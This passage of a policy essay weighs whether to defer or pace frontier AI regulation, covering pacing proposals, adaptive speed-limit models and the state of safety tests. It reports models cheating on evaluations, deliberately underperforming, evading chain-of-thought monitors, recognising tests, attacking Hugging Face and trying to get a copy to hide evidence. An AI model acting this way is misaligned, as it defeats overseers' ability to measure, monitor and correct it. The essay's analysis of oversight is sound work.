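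Khan's broader criticism is that OpenAI presents duties as a list when they have to be introduced in a certain order. Some could start soon, because legislators can base transparency duties on SB 53 and the EU's code of practice and copy whistleblower protections from existing American laws.

Incident reporting requires an agreed definition of an incident, which can take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and according to Khan there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. This supports Leicht's worry about vague triggers, even though the law concerned a much more familiar technology than AI.

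Audits require qualified auditors and common standards for them to check against. Researchers do not yet agree on methods for testing for loss of control or for measuring how far AI has begun to improve itself. If the methods take two years to develop and training and certifying the auditors takes another year, useful audits of those risks cannot begin for three years, even if Congress makes them compulsory sooner. The work that takes longest therefore has to start first. Khan adds that, because the United States has only about five frontier developers, government staff could perhaps do the assessments sooner than a new industry of private auditors could.

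Congress could override state laws much faster than CAISI could develop these tests. OpenAI says the override should come once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but Khan warns that a framework can exist on paper years before it works. An override at that point would free companies from SB 53's duties while the federal duties still had no usable tests or qualified assessors. Congress might also be slow to fix the mistake, since Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it is working.

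## The case for slowing development until research catches up

If tests for the worst dangers take years to develop, a government can also try to stop developers from building the dangerous models before those tests are ready. People who favour slowing development accept the usual argument for deferring standards, that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard should require. They conclude that development should wait for the research too.

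In the earlier worked example, the window averages 24 months, and the government could usefully postpone a repealable standard for about 4.6 months. If slower development doubled the window, that limit would double to about 9 months. This works only if the government slows the developers who would otherwise close the window. Slowing domestic companies gains little time if a foreign rival is about to close it. Safety research also has to continue at nearly its old speed, because a slowdown that held back research as much as development would leave researchers no further ahead.

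A limit on the speed of AI development is itself a binding rule, and it needs inspectors and penalties like any other standard. But legislators may be able to write it sooner, because it is easier to measure how much computing power a company uses for research than how dangerous its next model will be.

### From an open letter to a proposed speed limit

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter that prompted IFP's plan in July 2026, had 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

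The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to protect itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the headline's prisoner's dilemma, all the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others.

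In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so he now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them with more time.

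He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which worried him because a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done far more damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

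Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not say how much safer a year would make anyone, and evidence is needed on whether safety research is productive enough to justify his confidence. He also wrote that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. His company, Anthropic, is near the front, so it has an interest in that claim.

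In his November essay, Amodei made a speed limit one of five principles for a law. The limit targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait of its own.

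Forecasts suggest that such waits would delay powerful AI by roughly their own length or somewhat more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

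Critics who want a full stop consider Amodei's proposed slowdown far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

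### Four ways to slow a developer

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four options. The numbers in it are the group's examples.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models and use all their compute to serve customers | That no compute goes into training or improving models |
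| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | How the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the research |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | Each company may create less than 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself |

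Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The group would start with the pause because it is simple, then move to either the floors or the lag, and introduce the risk cap once assessors were ready.

Compute floors require a way to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much research does both. AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used the 25% reserved for safety to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would also have a reason to keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which could make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

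Like an if-then commitment, the nine-month lag should appeal to sceptics because it slows research considerably only if AI models improve so quickly that a nine-month-old model is much weaker than a new one. If models improve slowly, the old one is nearly as good and the rule has little effect on research.

In August the group thought the risk cap was the best option if it could be run well. Under the cap, a company could comply by making its models safer instead of just developing them more slowly. But the cap depends on measuring risk, which researchers have not worked out how to do. A government that used the cap to give the science of risk assessment time to develop would need that science first. By December the group preferred limits on the compute companies use for research, and Lifland thought disputed judgements about whether to block a model were unavoidable given the current state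 of risk assessment.

A cap of 1% a month is also much less strict than it sounds. The group itself points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each used the whole 1% every month, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months and nearly 60% after 30. Slower development would take more months, so the same monthly cap could permit more total risk, and legislators would need to limit the total as well.

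### Why a speed limit should change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a government should regulate a company that knows more than the government does and cares less about harm to others. Their model combines the two kinds of learning that Gans compared. Learning by doing happens when the company develops or deploys the technology on a larger scale, which is risky because the increase is irreversible. Learning by waiting delays the benefits.

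Their recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the government works out how far it would take the technology if it were in direct control, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The company may always go more slowly. The limit rises faster after good news and more slowly, or not at all, after bad news.

A hypothetical example shows why the limit should adapt. Suppose that society gains 1 a year from scaling up a technology if it is safe and loses 2 if it is dangerous. The company also gains 1 if it is safe but loses only 0.5 if it is dangerous. Society should go ahead only if the chance of safety is above two thirds, while the company will go ahead if it is above one third. The chance is 60% at first, and a test next year is equally likely to raise it to 80% or lower it to 40%.

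- If nobody regulates the company, it scales up at once, and society expects to lose 0.2 a year.
- If the government makes it wait a year and then lifts the limit whatever the test shows, the company scales up in either case. Society still expects to lose 0.2 in the second year.
- If the government lifts the limit only after good news, society expects to gain ½ × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.2 in the second year.

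Now suppose the test goes well but the company has private evidence that lowers the chance of safety to 20%. It will hold back even though the limit allows it to proceed, and society would want it to hold back too. The company is always more willing than society to take the risk, so when it is too worried to proceed, society should be too. Its extra knowledge can make the result better than the government expected but not worse.

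This is the idea behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem. The worst case for the government is a company that knows nothing the government doesn't already know. In that case, the limit gives the government exactly what it could achieve by running the technology itself, and no policy can guarantee more. The full proof is harder than the example because a company may also hold back while it waits for news.

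The government would keep to the adaptive limit over time, because each period's limit is what it would choose at that point anyway. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at the start, but the government could later do better by changing them, and a company that expects a change will plan around it. If the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy that gives the guarantee and leaves the government no reason to abandon it. A pause with a fixed end date lacks this property, since the government may reach that date with bad news and want an extension.

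The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the example, the government lets the company proceed despite a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, which would be reckless if the danger were a pandemic. The government also has to know the scale of the technology, estimate its dangers and enforce the limit. The model includes only one company, so no competitor can overtake it.

If a dangerous technology can become safe over time, the theorem also covers a slowdown that gives researchers time to find remedies. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a larger scale never speeds up the discovery of remedies. This assumption is disputable for AI, since stronger models might help researchers find them.

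### Would a year be enough?

The value of extra time depends on safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger from later models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive the research must be for a government to keep two promises at once. The first is to keep the hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, below a ceiling. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

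The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months, so the government has 30 months at most. The hazard is capped at about 4.9% a month for three companies combined.

In the model, danger comes from using the current model and from advancing to a stronger one. Gan calls these state hazard and step hazard. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

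hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling. Each halving of the hazard requires ln 2 of knowledge, so the number of halvings needed is

ln 57 / ln 2 ≈ 5.8

If a company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months but leaves no compute for developing the model. The 17-month estimate also assumes that research is as productive as Gan's central estimate. If it were less than 57% as productive, even 30 months of safety research alone would not be enough, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

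Gan then describes a policy that a company could follow in practice. For the first 12 months, the company does only safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months, so by then it has quadrupled, and one eighth of it provides as much as one half did a year earlier. The company can then follow the full-speed development schedule one year late while still using seven eighths of its compute for safety. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. The requirement is higher than 57% partly because advancing to the last model also brings step hazard, which adds another halving.

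At 69% productivity, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no services for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, because when services resume, the models are much better and the company has far more compute to run them.

If the government knew that research was as productive as the central estimate, it could choose a policy that loses customers less value. The company would do only safety research for seven and a half months and then divide its compute more evenly. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over the first two. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

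### Where the numbers come from

All of these figures depend on the judgements of one group. AI Futures Project supposed, as an illustration, that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe and that good regulation could cut it to around 40% without losing the lead to China. Gan treats the 40% figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve it, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

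The productivity estimate therefore amounts to the belief that a year of careful regulation would cut the risk nearly in half. Gan's model shows what follows if that belief is true, and how far the results change if research is less productive, but it cannot show that the belief is true. Gan says that the numbers are judgements and that nobody has measured safety productivity in these terms.

The choice of rule matters most when research is less productive than people hoped. With a ceiling on hazard, development has to wait until it is safe enough. Gan finds that the delay would grow from 12 months to 25 if research were half as productive, and to 52 if it were a quarter as productive. A rival could easily catch up in that time. With compute floors and fixed pauses, the dates don't change, but nobody can be sure how much risk will remain.

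Slowing development helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time, and otherwise it can make things worse. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. A lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

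### When to use the time

Existing models remain in use during a pause, so the danger from them continues. Gan compares this cost with the benefit of learning. Let *A* be the total hazard still to come, *m* the knowledge that a month of research adds, and *w* the monthly hazard of the model already in use. If development afterwards continues as it would have done, the value of a short pause, per month, is

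*mA* − *w*

At the start of the scenario, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. By month 16, a month of pause adds to the hazard, because the model in use has become dangerous and there is little development left that the new knowledge could make safer. The objection about existing models is therefore weak early on but decisive near the end.

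In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to wait before pausing. As Gan describes his multi-phase model, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one because safety research may be more productive with stronger models to study. In August, AI Futures Project likewise thought a slowdown would be most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI systems could help with the research.

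Gan tests this by letting research become three times as productive over the scenario. Pausing at the start is still best, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. A later pause is better only if half of that early knowledge also becomes useless for the final models. The best time for a 12-month pause is then a little after month 9, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Bostrom's point therefore makes little difference in this scenario, and a government that waited for the ideal moment could easily miss it. His point would matter much more if early research were almost useless for later models.

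Bostrom also lists a "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. Companies keep acquiring chips while development stops, so they can advance very quickly afterwards. In Gan's model that speed reduces the danger, because the world spends less time with each AI model. Even if safety research produced nothing, a one-year pause at the start would lower the modeled chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. But Gan's model assumes that moving quickly from one AI model to the next is no more dangerous than moving slowly. Most people who worry about an overhang think moving quickly is more dangerous, because a hurried company has less time to notice problems. Requiring gradual development after a pause would reduce this risk.

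### Would rivals catch up?

Gan's model represents the rival only as a deadline. AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, even though Chinese models were only four to eight months behind. The group thinks much of China's progress comes from using methods discovered by Americans or from "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

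A shorter lead would make both of Gan's promises harder to keep. If the rival needed only six months, development could last 24 months instead of 30. According to the same formulas, research would then have to be at least 72% as productive as the central estimate for any rule to keep both promises, and about 91% as productive for the learn-first policy to do so. The actual size of the lead therefore matters about as much as how well safety research is going.

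AI Futures Project has two replies to the fear that the United States would lose its lead over China by slowing down. The first is that the country could speed up again if China came close. The second is that companies that race ahead with poor security may have their best models stolen, so a slowdown that gave them time to protect the weights could lengthen the lead. Speeding up again would be hard, however, because the government would have to notice China's progress in time and then abandon its own safety rule under pressure.

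Even if these replies are right, a year may be too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any national lead allows, and that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei hopes to protect the American lead with controls on chips and chip-making equipment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports such measures and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. But the same controls could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

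### Who could order a slowdown?

AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make companies pace development with almost no preparation. But it acknowledges in the same proposal that some options may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may need a new law. Pacing would then face the problem it was meant to solve, because Congress would have to limit the pace of development before the technology moved on. A law imposing a temporary pause would at least be short enough to draft quickly.

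President Trump also opposes a slowdown. Alberto reports that he rejected one after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A law may be more likely in the new Congress, where Democrats have a majority, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than pacing and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

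Companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a law. Amodei proposed that they start by setting voluntary standards together, because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government that will not order a slowdown could still clarify which safety agreements are lawful, though this would not force companies to keep them.

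### What a delay costs

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. Gan counts only the value of the services that customers lose and does not weigh that loss against the risk of catastrophe.

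We can compare the policies roughly by assuming that a catastrophe would end all services and that nothing after five years counts. In Gan's scenario, more than nine tenths of the five-year value comes after the first two years, so we can multiply the services a policy preserves by its chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learn-first policy scores 0.87 × 0.92 = 0.80, while full speed scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

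The result depends on the assumed 75% risk at full speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If full speed carried a 5% risk and the learn-first policy reduced it in the same proportion, full speed would score 0.95 and the policy 0.87. Their scores would be equal at a risk of about 14%. For the policy that gives up less by delaying, but requires the government to be more confident about the research, the equivalent figure is about 4.6%.

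People who cared only about the next five years could accept the researchers' estimates and still reasonably support the cheaper policy over the more cautious one. Almost nobody would consider only five years when weighing a permanent loss of human control. Counting people's losses in later decades lowers both figures, although counting the patients who would die during a delay raises them.

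## Whether waiting yields the knowledge that standards need

People who would wait for evidence and people who would slow development both expect another year of research to lead to a better standard. That expectation can be checked against recent work, in which researchers have been trying to develop the missing tests and thresholds, and ways to fix a model that fails.

### Tests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a collection, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve predicts success half the time is the model's "50% time horizon". A regulator could, for example, require stricter controls on any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

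METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models more precise.

Five months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

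| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If stricter controls applied from 24 hours, the model would avoid them if cheating counted as failure and face them otherwise. Better tasks would help, but someone also has to decide how a safety rule should treat a model that cheats, and legislators could do that today. A regulator afraid of missing a danger might count cheating as success, since breaking into a test environment is a worrying skill.

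METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In a March note on sources of error, METR (2026) pointed out that about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none takes longer than 30 hours. For recent models, using a reasonable alternative curve lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

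METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. A regulator who had only the time horizon would have had no usable answer. METR improved its test between the two evaluations, but the models improved faster. Waiting therefore produced a better test for models with horizons of a few hours, but not for the models that a new standard would mainly concern.

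Longer tasks would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites Apollo Research's testing of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results could not reliably show whether it was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

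However much research improves testing, the worst behaviour that testers find will only be a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o agreed with users, even about self-harm. Casper and Mindermann write that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful ability. Better tests will catch more dangers, but a government that defers standards until a test can prove a model safe may wait indefinitely.

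### Thresholds

A threshold for biological weapons calls for slow, expensive laboratory trials, which most testers did not run in 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and divided them at random. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

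The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of the kind laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The detailed results are somewhat less reassuring, because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

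The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 315 people in each group, making it four times as large as this one.

Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at a doubling of a novice's chance of success. The best estimate, 1.4, is below that threshold, but the range extends above it. The safeguards would therefore apply if developers had to prove that their models were below the threshold, but not if the regulator had to prove that they were above it. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would not show who should bear the burden of proof or whether a doubling is too much. Hong and colleagues note that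 experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help to a novice.

Even so, the trial is good evidence that regulators can learn something by waiting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator who had seen only that result would probably have overestimated how much the models of the time could help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

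The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, so the models being tested changed before it ended. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case and recommend continuous testing.

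A threshold need not become outdated in this way. A rule against doubling a novice's chance of success would mean the same thing in 2028, although someone would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of models. If each trial takes eight weeks to run and then six months to publish, the result will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. Regulators could shorten the delay by requiring interim results, but growing the cells would still take weeks.

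Some companies acted without waiting for such evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This was a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, because a company can loosen a filter if later trials show it is unnecessary.

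### Ways to fix a model

A standard is also easier to justify if developers know how to meet it. The most encouraging recent evidence that research can show them how comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deceiving users, flattering them and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, and had AI agents research how to mitigate them. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

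An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open-weight model, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It could then see its own results and those of the other agents before trying again. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

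Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one test unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

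In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 60 hours, found training data that raised Opus 4.8's safety score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This matters for anyone who hopes AI will speed up safety research, because a weaker model produced most of the improvement in a stronger one.

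Reducing a failure is not the same as eliminating it, however. In two runs on flattery, the agents achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues also list several reasons for caution:

- The method works only for failures that somebody can already measure. Rare or unknown failures have no test to improve on.
- Nobody has checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.
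- The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.
- Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes experiments slow. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more basic worry that, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by setting the tests in advance, but their results are only as reliable as those tests.

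Safety methods can also stop working. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or sabotage. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. About a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could avoid detection when it deliberately underperformed on tests and sometimes when it committed sabotage.

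OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. These two findings are hard to interpret together, because fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 90% of cases, so they raise 90 flags. If Astra gets 45 flags and the monitors still catch 90%, it has misbehaved 50 times. If they now catch only 45%, it has misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol.

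The improvement may well be real. OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it asked for it, and other tests also showed Astra respecting limits more often. But METR had warned of this kind of ambiguity in June. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice anything worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

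The decline supports Leicht's warning about moving targets. A law passed in 2025 that told developers to monitor the chain of thought would now require them to watch a weaker signal. It would have remained more useful if it had instead required developers to show how much planted sabotage their monitors catch, because the results would have revealed the decline.

Without any rule, developers can also choose designs that make a good safety method useless. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which run information through the same parts of the model repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning before writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to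 lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of a similar problem in training, where developers who train a model on the output of its monitors risk making the monitors less reliable.

A government that postpones a standard may therefore find that it knows more about some safety methods and can no longer use others.

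### Evidence that does not come with time

So far the evidence has come mainly from research that can continue whether or not a government regulates. Other evidence appears only when people use a model. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Laboratory tests might never have revealed this problem. They suggest testing products as doctors test drugs, first with a few people under controlled conditions and then more widely.

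This supports Gans's argument that regulators learn from use. If a binding standard required such a gradual release, with a report on each stage, the regulator would learn sooner than it would from news reports, and fewer people would be exposed.

Some of the most useful evidence already exists inside companies. METR relied on OpenAI for much of what it used to judge GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model with safeguards removed, and an account of internal incidents. In some of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

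METR adds that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A legal duty to give evaluators access could provide this, but another year of research outside the companies would not.

How much researchers still need to learn also varies greatly by harm. For AI-generated sexual images of children, Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and say the main challenges are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Assessing the risk of losing control of AI, by contrast, is still more prediction than empirical science. Postponing all safety duties for the same period would make little sense if some need years of research and others need none.

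Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. This remark carries less weight than their judgements about the science because their agenda covers technical research, not policy. Still, they want more funding for research, so they had little to gain by saying that research was not the main problem.

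For risks that have not yet caused harm, they recommend early assessment and ways for outsiders to see what developers are doing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* similarly argues for disclosure duties.

### How to measure safety productivity

People would disagree much less about waiting if they could measure safety productivity, which Gan had to estimate by judgement. Measuring it would require separating the progress of safety research from the growing difficulty of the problem.

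One way to do this is to test each new model twice, once with the previous generation's safety methods and once with the current ones. The following failure rates are hypothetical.

| Model | Safety methods | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4% |
| New | Old | 8% |
| New | New | 3% |

With the old methods, the new model fails twice as often as the old model, so research must halve the failure rate once to offset the effect of greater capability. Better methods reduce the new model's failures from 8% to 3%, which is log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 halvings. Research is therefore ahead by 0.4 halvings per generation. If the new model had failed 16% of the time with the old methods and 6% with the new ones, research would have been just as productive but would have fallen behind by 0.6 halvings, because greater capability would have quadrupled the failure rate.

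Published results provide only part of such a measurement. If the 29% improvement on flattery meant 29% fewer failures, it would be about half of one halving, whereas Gan's scenario requires nearly six halvings. OpenAI's drop in flags would be a full halving between models that appeared about ten weeks apart, but part of it may reflect weaker monitoring. Like the flattery figure, it doesn't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

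Evaluators could correct for weaker monitoring by planting known cases of misbehaviour and measuring what share the monitors catch. Dividing the number of flags by that share estimates how often the model really misbehaved. The planted cases would have to resemble what a model would do by itself, which is hard to guarantee.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that completed 54,000 tasks without a failure could still fail about once in every 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents perform millions of tasks a day could see dozens of failures daily. To learn about failures that rare, evaluators would need incident reports from real use as well as tests.

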